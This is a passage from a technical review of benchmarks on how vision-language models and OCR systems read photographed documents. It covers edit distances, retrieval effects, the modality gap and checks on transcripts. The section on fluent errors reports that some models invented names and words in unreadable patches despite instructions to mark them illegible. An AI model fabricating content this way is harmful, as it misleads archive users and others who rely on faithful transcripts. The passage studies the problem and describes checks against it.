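Du and colleagues measured only transcription, not question answering. They started with 981 digital documents in English and Chinese and made 981 simulated photographs and 400 real ones. The real photographs show 100 of the documents, each under four difficult conditions. A commercial service then flattened all 1,381 images to remove perspective distortion and page curl.

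The score is an edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's output into the correct output, relative to length. It ranges from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst). The overall score is the mean of separate distances for text, formulas, tables and reading order. The results are for English pages.

| Model | Digital original | Photographed | Flattened |
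|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 |
| dots.ocr | 12.5 | 33.7 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| MonkeyOCR | 14.6 | 46.4 | 18.8 |
| olmOCR2 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-vision | 22.5 | 54.7 | 30.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 25.5 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| Kimi-VL | 36.5 | 69.6 | 41.1 |

The first five are specialised document readers and the rest are general vision-language models. Du and colleagues report that the specialised readers deteriorated by an average of 25 points and the general models by 18. PaddleOCR-VL was the most accurate of the ten on digital originals, but its distance more than tripled on photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, lost only 3.4 points.

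For the specialised readers in the table, flattening recovered 79 to 88% of the performance lost on photographs. Its effect on layout is especially clear. PaddleOCR-VL's reading-order distance rose from 4.5 on originals to 29.1 on photographs and fell to 9.1 after flattening. On a 100-point measure of table similarity, where higher is better, MonkeyOCR dropped from 81.3 to 33.1 and recovered to 77.2. Much of the harm therefore came from shifts in the text's position, and software could still read the characters once the page was flattened.

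Du and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to blur and uneven light, which flattening does not address. This is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it. The name of the service they used, "crop enhance image", suggests that it may also improve the picture, and flattening can introduce new distortions. GLM-4.5V did slightly better on the flattened images than on the originals, which would be odd if the service had only undone part of the damage. On Chinese pages, the same five specialised readers recovered less, between 41 and 69%. Chinese characters pack more strokes into the same space, so any remaining blur may hide more of them.

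The errors that remain after flattening still matter for numbers. PaddleOCR-VL's distance for text alone was 4.1 on originals, 29.5 on photographs and 10.0 on flattened images. If errors affected each digit independently at those rates, a four-digit amount would be read correctly 85%, 25% and 66% of the time. These estimates are only a rough guide because real errors cluster, for example when an OCR system skips a whole paragraph. Still, they show why a transcript that looks 90% right is not good enough for adding up a column of amounts.

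### School problems photographed with a phone

*MATHREAL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses real photographs for its test. It draws 2,000 mathematics problems from 1.5 million pictures that users had uploaded. The selected problems are all in Chinese, and each has a figure needed to solve it. Annotators rated each picture for 14 conditions, including blur, bad exposure, shadow, glare, rotation, tilt, perspective, bent paper, handwritten answers and print showing through from the back.

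For 175 of the problems, the researchers found a clean version of the image on the web and gave both versions to 24 models. On average the models scored 6 points higher on the clean images, but the gap varied widely. Llama-4-Maverick gained 13.3 points, o3 12.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning 11.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.3% on both versions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro scored about 3 points higher on the photographs. All these models have newer successors.

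If a model's result changes on a quarter of the 175 questions, chance alone can shift the comparison by about 7 points in either direction. The apparent advantage of photographs for two models may therefore be due to chance, while the larger gains on clean images are harder to attribute to it.

The photographs also differ from the clean images in more than quality. Some contain a pupil's markings or a handwritten answer, which Feng and colleagues found modestly helped Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This help makes the damage from poor image quality look smaller than it is. A clean version available on the web may also have been in a model's training data, which would raise the clean score for reasons unrelated to legibility and make the damage look larger.

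Rotation lowered the share of problems solved completely by about 25 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and about 20 for Doubao-seed-1.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were largely unaffected, which Feng and colleagues attribute to training on rotated images, though they did not test that explanation. The clerk can easily avoid the risk by turning the photograph upright before sending it.

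Grok-4's trouble came mostly from having to read problems as images at all, so better images would not have fixed every failure. It solved 5.6% of the 175 problems from photographs and only 12.7% from clean images. On a larger set of 480 problems, it scored 5.4% from the photograph alone but 57.7% when it also received the correct question text and a written description of the figure.

### Newer models, sorted by image condition

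*CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent models in this group of studies. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark has 7,093 samples and five kinds of task: transcribing text, restoring structure, locating an item on the page, extracting named fields and answering questions. Annotators labelled every sample for ten factors, including image quality, lighting, capture method and text layout.

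The method of capture mattered comparatively little, as six leading models did about as well on photographs as on scans, screenshots and reproduced images. Low resolution and blur lowered scores for most of the six, and shadows caused noticeable differences between them. Rotation, perspective, dense small print and text running in several directions were also difficult. Qwen3.7-Plus was the steadiest across most conditions, while Claude Opus 4.8 did notably worse where smears or stamps covered the text.

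These comparisons rely on a small number of defective images. Annotators rated 91.5% of the images as clear, leaving about 600 with any quality defect, spread across several defects and five tasks. Peng and colleagues excluded a category only if it had fewer than five valid samples for a model. They also describe a method for isolating each factor's effect, but the scores they report by condition are plain averages. If blurred images are more often receipts, part of the apparent effect of blur is due to the images being receipts.

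Scores vary widely by document type. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.8 on books and 58.1 on receipts, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.1 and 42.5. But these averages combine five tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 2.6 at locating items on a page, against 82.9 at transcribing text. Some models in the benchmark found the right place but gave its coordinates in the wrong format. A low average on receipts may therefore reflect how often the tasks required coordinates as well as how well the model could read a crumpled receipt.

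### Are the best models the most fragile?

Two results in the tables above could suggest that improving accuracy on clean images reduces robustness. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes reasoning tokens before it answers, had the highest clean accuracy of all 18 systems on charts, diagrams and tables. Under the worst condition it fell from 78.2% to about 49%, while Gemini-3-Flash fell from 71.5% to about 62%. Someone who tested the two only on clean charts would have picked the one that does worse under that condition. Similarly, PaddleOCR-VL was best on digital originals but well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on photographs.

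However, the claim does not hold in general. On the documents in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Gemini-3-Flash had the highest clean accuracy and the second-highest worst-case retention, just behind its own version with reasoning. Across all 18 systems, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher worst-case retention on documents (correlation 0.73, calculated from the paper's results), but the two were almost uncorrelated on charts, diagrams and tables (0.02).

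Closed models lead less clearly than the paper concludes. The two configurations of Gemini-3-Flash, a closed model, had the best results. But GPT-5.2, also closed, kept 0.799 of its accuracy on documents in the worst case, less than the open models Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and InternVL3.5-14B. Size is no better at predicting how much accuracy a model keeps. InternVL3.5-14B kept more than the 38-billion-parameter version on both sets, although the uncertainty on documents is wide enough that the difference there could be due to chance.

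Training may explain the pattern better than accuracy or size. Du and colleagues suggest that general models have seen more varied and noisier images, whereas many specialised readers rely on steps designed for flat, rectangular pages. But Kimi-VL and Doubao-1.6-vision are general models too, and they deteriorated by more than 30 points. Companies do not publish enough about their training data to confirm or rule out this explanation, so determining a model's robustness requires testing it on damaged images.

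### Does simulated damage predict real damage?

The experiments that isolated one kind of image damage created it with software, while those that used real cameras mixed several kinds. Before relying on simulations, a tester needs to know that they reduce a model's performance about as much as real damage does. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* does not claim this and states that it does not aim to simulate real-world degradation.

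Simulations can also cover the wrong range. The pilot rotated images by a few degrees, but phone photographs often arrive sideways or upside down. A 14% loss for a slight tilt does not show how much a quarter turn would reduce performance. Feng and colleagues found a drop of about 25 points for rotated photographs, but they used a different model and different questions.

The photographed scores from Du and colleagues do not settle the question either, because they pool simulated images with real ones, and 71% of the images are simulated. PaddleOCR-VL's 37.5 is an average over both, so its scores on the two kinds of image could differ widely. Each of the 100 documents that the researchers photographed also counts five times in the pool, once as a simulation and four times as photographs, while every other document counts once.

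Comparisons between benchmarks give only weak evidence about whether robustness to artificial damage carries over to real photographs. Gemini models lost little under artificial damage, on the mixed photographs and on the real homework pictures, which suggests that it does. But GPT-5.1 kept nearly 99% of its accuracy on average when software damaged the documents, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 kept about 78% and 77% on real homework photographs. Differences in model generation, task, language or kind of image could explain that gap.

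Selection also biases sets of real images. Feng and colleagues kept a picture only if three models agreed that it showed one complete problem, and annotators then removed any with missing text, so the worst photographs were left out of the test. An archive of old scans could have the opposite bias, because its pages would have faded ink, unusual typefaces and handwriting as well as damage from the scanner, and it would be impossible to tell from a low score which of these was responsible.

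A paired test of this question needs three versions of each page: the digital original, a copy with simulated damage and a photograph of the printed page. DocPTBench already has all three for 100 documents, so scoring its simulated and real images separately would answer the question for transcription. The clerk's company could run the same test on a few dozen delivery notes whose totals it knows. If simulated damage and real photographs cause similar losses, the company can make further test images with software. Otherwise, it has to keep photographing printed pages.

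## What transcription errors do to the answer

The OCR transcript of the delivery note may contain wrong characters, or it may have every character right but lack the formatting. OCR can lose the layout of a table, the level of a heading, or the raised position of the 2 in 10², which then reads 102.

Many systems also run a search before the model answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software cuts documents into passages and gives the model only the few that best match the question. An OCR error can then cause harm in either the search or the answer. If "delivery note 4471" becomes "delivery note 4411", the search may return a different note, and the model reasons correctly about the wrong delivery. Even if the search finds the right passage, a wrong amount in it can make the total wrong. Lost formatting can also affect both steps. The lower half of a table without its column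 headings is a poor match for a question about missing items, and a model that receives it anyway has to guess which number is the price.

### OHRBench and its graded noise

Zhang and colleagues released OHRBench in December 2024 as the first benchmark to follow OCR errors through both steps. To produce transcription errors of varying severity, they applied one weak distortion (such as a paper texture), one strong distortion (such as warping), or two randomly chosen distortions to the page images before OCR. To produce formatting noise, they inserted surplus markup into the correct text at rates of 10, 30 and 60%.

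A question counted as affected if less than 95% of its evidence survived in the noisy text. When transcription errors affected more than 60% of the questions, most search methods and language models lost nearly half of their performance. Searching by meaning instead of exact words did not help much. Formatting noise hardly mattered for questions on plain text, but for those on tables, formulas and charts, it lowered search performance by up to 12.7% and answering performance by up to 9.1%.

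The next table uses real OCR output instead of graded noise. The last two columns show word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, both of which now have successors.

| Source of the text | Edit distance | Evidence found by search | Answer from the right page | Search, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 0 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
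| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |

Even the best transcript lowered the final score by 14%. GOT and Marker had almost the same edit distance, but answers from Marker's text scored 5 points higher. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the lowest edit distance of the four, yet it scored 8.8 on questions that depend on reading order, compared with 17.8 for MinerU.

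The effect of a transcript also depends on the model that receives it. Qwen2-7B scored higher with text from Microsoft's Azure OCR than with text from MinerU (33.8 against 30.5), but Llama-3.1-8B scored lower (24.0 against 28.5). Zhang and colleagues suspect that Azure's own formatting tags cause the difference.

### Right characters, wrong contract

In one example from a newer benchmark, a contract's delivery deadline of "ninety (90)" days was struck out and replaced with "sixty (60)". The OCR system copied every character but dropped the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model could not determine which deadline applied and attributed the contradiction to drafting errors.

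For *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) collected 570 documents, most of them of eleven difficult types. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, answered questions using transcripts from different OCR systems. On documents where colour, underlining or strikethrough carries meaning, the average OCR score was 82.9%, but only 52.8% of the answers were right. On watermarked pages, the average OCR score was slightly lower, at 80.5%, but 90.2% of the answers were right. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers wrote the questions for the first group by hand to ask about things like red or underlined text.

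The paper also compares transcripts from PaddleOCR-VL with the correct text to find out which step failed. On very long or very wide pages, the share of evidence found and the answer accuracy both fell by 20 to 22 points, so most of the damage probably happened in the search. On documents with meaningful styling, the share of evidence found fell by 11 points and accuracy by 41. The search often found the right passage, but the transcript had lost the formatting the question was about. The exact size of these losses is uncertain because the paper gives GPT-5's accuracy on the correct text as 100% in one place and 89.76% in another.

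### Searching page images instead

A system can search pages without transcribing them by comparing the question with images of the pages. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4,196 documents from a US government archive, sorted by scan quality. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the right document was among the first five results.

| Condition | Text from Llama 3.2 90B | Text from Nougat | Page images, ColQwen2 |
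|---|---|---|---|
| Digital original | 64.2 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| Good scan | 65.3 | 43.0 | 35.7 |
| Flawed scan | 61.0 | 40.9 | 30.0 |
| Almost illegible | 59.3 | 30.1 | 31.1 |

With the better OCR system, text search beat image search at every level of scan quality, and its performance fell less as the scans got worse. But the OCR model had 90 billion parameters and the image model had 7 billion. A text-only model also wrote the questions, presumably from transcripts, which may favour text search. On part of ViDoRe, a benchmark of clean pages, image search did better, scoring 66.7% against 40.6% for text. ColQwen2 had trained on pairs of questions and pages from that benchmark, so familiarity with the material may matter more than the choice between text and image.

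Images can also replace the transcript in the answering step. When Sun and colleagues still searched by text but gave GPT-5 the page images, its average accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 52.9%. Accuracy improved mainly on the styled documents, from 40.3% to 51.6%. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, with the small model Qwen2-VL-7B, an image-based system did better than the best transcript on charts (30.6 against 22.7) but worse on plain text (50.7 against 54.1). These results favour a transcript for running text and an image for whatever the transcript leaves out, although newer vision-language models could change this.

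### Why the average error rate predicts so little

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the character error rate (CER), which is the edit distance from the correct text divided by that text's length. It weights every character equally, but a language model can repair some errors and not others. Of the almost 12 million possible five-letter strings, only some thousands are English words, so "prlce" is almost certainly "price". But all 10,000 four-digit strings are possible amounts, so 8160 contains no sign that the correct amount was 3160. CER also doesn't reflect the size of a numerical error. Misreading 3160 as 8160 adds 5,000 euros and misreading it as 3168 adds 8, but both count as one wrong character.

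In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) used about 60,000 questions to compare answers from raw and corrected OCR of historical texts in three languages. French had a lower average character error rate than English (5.2% versus 9.9%), but its answers got worse by more. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share of responses that contained the reference answer fell from 57.6% with corrected text to 46.1% with raw text in French, and from 60.0% to 54.3% in English.

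Part of this loss comes from spelling. The measure accepts only the exact reference answer, so a model that copies "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor) fails even though a reader would understand it. The French answers were longer, which leaves more room for such mismatches. By BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the same model lost less than 5% in either language. In German the share fell from 16.4% to 6.5%, but a native speaker rated the correctness of the German reference answers at 1.59 out of 5, so this figure is of little use. All the models in the study now have successors.

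The difference between text a model can repair and values it can't is clearer in business documents. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) had five older models with 2 to 8 billion parameters extract fields from receipts and forms. On one set of receipts, Qwen2.5-7B returned 99.5% of the fields from clean text and 99.4% from OCR text, but the share with exactly the right value fell from 68.7% to 57.4%. Returning the fields was easy because the prompt listed all four. On forms, where the model had to find the field names itself, the share of exact values fell from 50.4% to 24.8%. How accurately a model transcribes a page is also only weakly related to how accurately it answers directly from the image.

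### Eighty digits

The delivery note has 20 four-digit amounts, or 80 digits. If OCR misreads each digit with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

A transcript that is 99% accurate therefore has at least one wrong amount more often than not. The cost of the missing items depends on only four amounts, or 16 digits, which are all right 85% of the time. For the whole column to be right 95% of the time, the error rate would have to be about 0.064%, or one digit in 1,560.

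When errors cluster, they leave more notes untouched and do more damage to the others, even if the average error rate stays at 1%. Suppose a smudge always ruins a whole amount, so that 1% of amounts are wrong in all four digits. Then 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the notes have a perfect column. If OCR instead fails completely on one note in a hundred and reads the rest perfectly, 99% of the columns are right. The heavier damage makes the bad notes easier to notice.

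Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found that errors were strongly clustered in transcriptions of 175 microfilmed pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The vision-language model Qwen 3.6, in reasoning mode, had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.72% per page but a mean of 11.17%, because a few pages went badly wrong. If the clerk treated the mean as an independent error rate for each digit, the clerk would expect almost no column of 80 digits to be fully correct. Using the median, the clerk would expect one in four to be correct. Neither number predicts the accuracy of the next delivery note well, so a tester should count how many notes have every amount right.

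### Fluent text that is not on the page

Older OCR systems classify shapes, and their errors are often easy to spot. A vision-language model generates a transcript as it generates any other text, so its errors can be fluent Spanish. Gardella and colleagues compared 17 systems that run locally, which excludes closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. Some vision-language models added people to legible lists of names, and others replaced one person or country with another. Given a patch with no readable text, most of the models whose output they show wrote plausible words, although they had been instructed to mark unreadable passages as illegible and not to invent text. The study does not measure how often these errors occur, but even one invented name is serious in an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses.

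Bayes' rule shows how language habits can fill a gap. For a reader who combines the image with the text so far,

P(word | image, text so far) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word | text so far)

Suppose the shape of a blurred digit makes 3 twice as likely as 8, but the lines above make 8 five times as likely as 3. The reader should then choose 8, with odds of 5 to 2. If the digit is illegible, the reader has only the lines above to go on. A model can behave similarly without calculating these factors separately. Surya, one of the tested systems, often turned unclear Spanish words into English ones, which suggests that it had learned English patterns more strongly than Spanish ones.

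This explanation works less well for the substituted names and countries. Most of the original words were clearly legible, so the image should have outweighed any expectation from the text. Gardella and colleagues think the model departs from what is on the page as it generates text, but their examples cannot show why.

Fluent errors are harder to catch because they lack the signs that a reader or a spellchecker relies on. A language model can also remove those signs when it works from an ordinary transcript. In one of Anvari's receipts, OCR turned the date 7/6/2016 into "7/0z018", which is obviously broken. Qwen2.5-7B returned 7/02/2018, a valid but incorrect date.

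Asking a model to correct the transcript carries the same risk. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), correction increased every pipeline's edit distance, partly because the models modernised old spellings and partly because they introduced new errors. But the result depends on the model. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max improved transcripts of old newspapers, while the smaller Qwen3 32B raised one OCR system's character error rate from 3.66% to 4.80%.

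### Checks that expose a false transcript

A fluent transcript shows no sign of its errors, so a check has to use information that a wrong reading would contradict. If the supplier prints a total for all 20 lines, ordinary software can add up the transcribed amounts and compare the sum with that total. This catches any single wrong digit in the amounts, but it misses errors that cancel out. It also misses ticks that have slipped down a line, because the amounts stay the same. A second check, such as comparing each line's amount with its quantity times unit price, can catch amounts that have moved to the wrong item.

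A receipt in Anvari's study shows how a total can reveal prices matched to the wrong items. Four items cost 25,000, 28,000, 28,000 and 7,000, for a total of 88,000. OCR read every number correctly but shifted the prices, so that each item appeared beside the next item's price and the last item appeared beside the total. The model then returned three wrong prices. The four misaligned prices add up to 151,000 instead of 88,000.

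Item numbers and bank account numbers often contain a checksum that can reveal a misread digit, but amounts of money don't. To check an eight-digit barcode number, software multiplies the digits alternately by 3 and 1 and adds the results, which must total a multiple of 10. The number 73513537 passes, with a sum of 70. Misreading any of its 3s as an 8 raises the sum by 5 or 15, so the number fails.

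For those, the clerk can use a second reader, preferably a different kind of OCR system. If two readers each misread 1% of digits independently, they will disagree on one or two of the 80, and the clerk can check those against the photograph. The chance that both misread the same digit anywhere in the column is about 0.8%, though it is higher in practice because the same smudge can cause both errors. This check works better on invented text, because Gardella and colleagues found that different models put different words in the same unreadable patch. They suggest combining older OCR with vision-language models but have not tested this.

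## How to tell a reading failure from a reasoning failure

A wrong transcript explains only some of the wrong answers about photographs. A model asked only to transcribe the delivery note may get all 20 lines right, but still report five missing items when it works directly from the image. A sharper photograph may not help in that case. Three runs on the same questions can separate reading failures from reasoning failures.

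### Three runs on the same questions

In the first run, the model solves each question from correct digital text, which shows how well it does the task without having to read an image. In the second, it solves the same questions from the image. In the third, called two-pass transcription, the model first only transcribes the image, then solves the questions from its transcript in a fresh query that doesn't include the image. All three runs must use the same instructions, answer format and limit on reasoning tokens.

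In terms of accuracy, the modality gap then splits into two parts:

text − image = (text − transcript) + (transcript − image)

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, call the first part the perception-control gap, which is the accuracy the model loses because its transcript differs from the original. The second part is the accuracy it loses by working from the image instead of its own transcript. They say there is a reasoning-access gap when the first part is close to zero and the second is not. In that case, the model can read the problem and solve it as text, but often fails when given the image.

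The table shows what different results would mean for the clerk's task. The numbers are invented percentages of delivery notes answered correctly.

| Text | Image | Transcript | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | The task itself, because the model miscounts or adds badly even on clean text |
| 90 | 70 | 70 | Reading, because the transcript has lost or changed something |
| 90 | 70 | 90 | Working from the image, although the model can transcribe it |
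| 90 | 70 | 80 | Both, in equal parts |
| 90 | 88 | 70 | Transcription, which loses something visible in the image, such as the line a tick is on |

If a model scores far higher on transcripts than on the original text, the two runs probably differed in their prompts or scoring, because a transcript cannot contain more of the question than the original.

The test does not fully justify the term "reasoning-access gap". A good transcript shows that the model can read the page when transcribing is its only task, but it may read less accurately while solving the problem. Any digit it misreads then still counts towards the reasoning-access gap.

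### What remains when the transcript is good

Lau and colleagues turned the 500 math problems in the MATH-500 benchmark into images of black text on a white background. They requested step-by-step reasoning in every run and averaged each score over three repetitions.

| Model | Text | Image | Transcript | Lost through transcription | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 37.3% | 44.7% | 0.3 | 7.5 |
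| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 39.9% | 52.9% | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 58.3% | 64.8% | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 70.9% | 76.4% | −0.9 | 5.5 |

All four models did about as well from their own transcripts as from the original text, so the whole gap belongs in the last column. When the researchers forced the same text into a square image, transcription was slightly less accurate, but the remaining loss was still 7 to 13 points.

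They also compared transcripts and answers question by question. Of the 144 problems that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong from images, it had transcribed 133, or 92%, correctly. This is weak evidence against a reading problem. A high share was almost inevitable, because the model had transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and also fails about a quarter of them from text, with no image to read. The error rates are more informative. The model failed 27% of the problems it had transcribed correctly and 69% of those it had not (11 of 16). The error rate was much higher on misread problems, but there were too few of them to explain the gap. Some of the 16 may also have been harder problems with longer formulas.

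A model can reason correctly about a question shown as an image and still give the wrong final answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked which power of 4 equals 8, once in text and once in an image. It worked out the exponent 3/2 both times. It answered 3/2 to the text version, but it answered 4 to the power of 3/2 to the image version, which is just the 8 given in the question.

The gap also appears in newer models. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, switching from text to images lowered Gemma 4 31B's score from 76.1% to 66.0%, Qwen3.6-27B's from 73.9% to 65.6%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 82.0% to 77.8%. On MATH-500, all three lost only 2 to 3 points. This comparison has no transcript run, so misread formulas could account for part of the loss.

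### Five ways to present a question

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, ran a broader version of the test on seven models and seven benchmarks. For five of the benchmarks, they drew the questions as black text on a white 1280 × 720 pixel image. For the other two, they used real pages from research paper PDFs and Wikipedia screenshots.

The models received each question in up to five ways: as text, as an image alone, as an image with a typed instruction, and as an image to transcribe in either one pass or two. In one-pass transcription, the model is prompted to transcribe the image and then solve the task in the same response. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

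| Model | Text | Image alone | Image and typed instruction | One-pass transcription | Two-pass transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
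| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 18.0% | 94.8% |

InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B show the pattern of a reasoning-access gap. Both performed much worse with the image alone but recovered fully with two-pass transcription. The image alone barely lowered the performance of the other five models. OpenAI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have since released newer models.

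Much of the table has little to do with reading or reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the problems from the image alone, so it could read and reason about them, but it solved only 4.5% when a typed instruction accompanied the image. Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% from correct text and 55.1% from its own transcripts of the same problems. These differences suggest that the form of the prompt changed how the model answered or whether the scorer could find an answer. The example prompts include an instruction to put only the final answer between two markers, but no instruction to write out steps.

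The clearest sign of unusable answers comes from one-pass transcription, where InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B scored exactly 0 on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Guessing should give about 25%, and even a model that reads badly picks some right options by chance, so the scorer presumably found no valid answers at all. A tester should therefore count unusable answers separately before drawing any conclusion from the three runs.

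Two-pass transcription can also lower scores by itself. GPT-5.2 fell from 95.8% to 68.2% on GSM8K, although it did well with the images. On ARC, five of the seven models scored at least 20 points lower from their transcripts than from text, but four of those five came within 3 points of their text score when they used the image directly. A low transcript score therefore does not prove that the model cannot read the image, even when the text is crisp.

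On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, InternVL3-8B, Pixtral-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B all scored 0 after two-pass transcription, though Qwen3-VL-8B had solved 82.9% from the image. Sun and colleagues suspect that the transcripts lost white space, including the indentation that Python uses to group commands. The scores come from a single attempt per problem, but a drop from 82.9% to 0 is too large to be due to chance.

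### Shorter answers and coded errors

*Reading, Not Thinking* concludes that images make models less likely to reason. Its most direct evidence is response length. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text inputs and 32 for image inputs, a 19-fold drop. Pixtral-12B's average fell from 115 to 23, a fivefold drop. The paper gives average lengths only for these two models.

In one of its examples, a hiker on a 12-mile trail has covered 6 miles in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. Given the problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B calculated that she had one hour left for the remaining 6 miles and answered 6 miles per hour. Given the problem as an image, it wrote only the answer, 12.

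Shorter responses were not always less accurate, however. When the questions changed from text to images, Pixtral-12B's score fell from 84.6% to 61.8% on ARC but rose from 37.9% to 42.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Recalling a fact takes fewer steps than working out a hiker's speed, so a short answer probably hurts accuracy less on MMLU.

The researchers then sorted 4,195 errors by type. GPT-5.2 proposed categories from a sample of 1,000 errors, people reviewed every change, and a human expert organized the results into a final list. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors when the input was text and 16.7% when it was images. Format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed, which Sun and colleagues take to mean that image input doesn't impair the models' knowledge or logic.

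The shares do not support this conclusion, because the total number of errors also changed. On MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B got 21.6% of the questions wrong when they were given as text and 29.0% when they were given as images. If factual errors made up the same share of the errors in both cases, there were about a third more of them with images.

The categories also make reading errors hard to find. The instructions for one of the reliability checks say to use the calculation category for any error involving numbers, and to use the category for misread questions only rarely. Some of the additional calculation errors may therefore be reading errors, especially where the response was a single wrong number.

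A further argument is that transcription errors correlated only weakly with accuracy. Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between the share of wrongly transcribed words and accuracy was −0.238. (This was accuracy from images according to the main text, but accuracy from transcripts according to the appendix.) A weak correlation should be expected even if misreading lowers accuracy. GPQA questions are easy to transcribe and hard to answer, so pooling them with school arithmetic hides the effect of transcription errors on any one task.

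### Fonts, sizes and real pages

How the text looks can matter as much as whether it is presented as an image. Sun and colleagues rendered the same questions in a standard font, inverted colours, a typewriter-like font and a font that imitates handwriting. The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and the handwriting font lowered it the most. For most models, accuracy held steady until the resolution fell below half the original, then dropped sharply.

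With real pages, the gap between text and image inputs sometimes reversed. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, all five models tested did better with images of the PDF pages than with the digital text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text and 77.3% with the images. *Reading, Not Thinking* attributes the reversal to the many documents in the models' training data.

The paper's control suggests another cause. When GPT-5.2 received the same papers as plain text drawn on images, it still scored 70.5%, 19 points more than with digital text. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the look of a real page, and something about the digital version may have put the model at a disadvantage. The paper is also inconsistent about which questions these scores cover. According to the main text, they exclude questions that depend on tables and figures, but the appendix labels the same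 scores as covering only those questions. If the appendix is right, images of the PDF pages had an obvious advantage.

The Wikipedia screenshots gave the opposite result for some models. InternVL3.5-8B, which lost nothing on GSM8K, fell from 98.0% with text to 83.5% with a screenshot and a typed instruction. The test had only 100 questions, and part of this drop may come from different content, because the wording of the screenshots did not always match the digital passages.

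### Outside transcripts and blank images

In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions and came to a different conclusion. Two-thirds of the questions are about a picture, which the model receives in every run. The runs differ only in whether the question is typed text or an image of that text.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.6 points when the question was converted to an image (81.9% to 80.3%), while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 (69.5% to 57.8%). Both have newer successors. Larger models did not always lose less. InternVL3.5-241B lost 13.7 points, while the far smaller MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3.

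For two of the models, the researchers added transcripts from outside OCR systems.

| Form of the question | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Digital text | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| Image of the text | 52.3% | 50.2% |
| Transcript by Tesseract | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| Transcript by DeepSeek-OCR | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Transcript by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0% | 56.9% |

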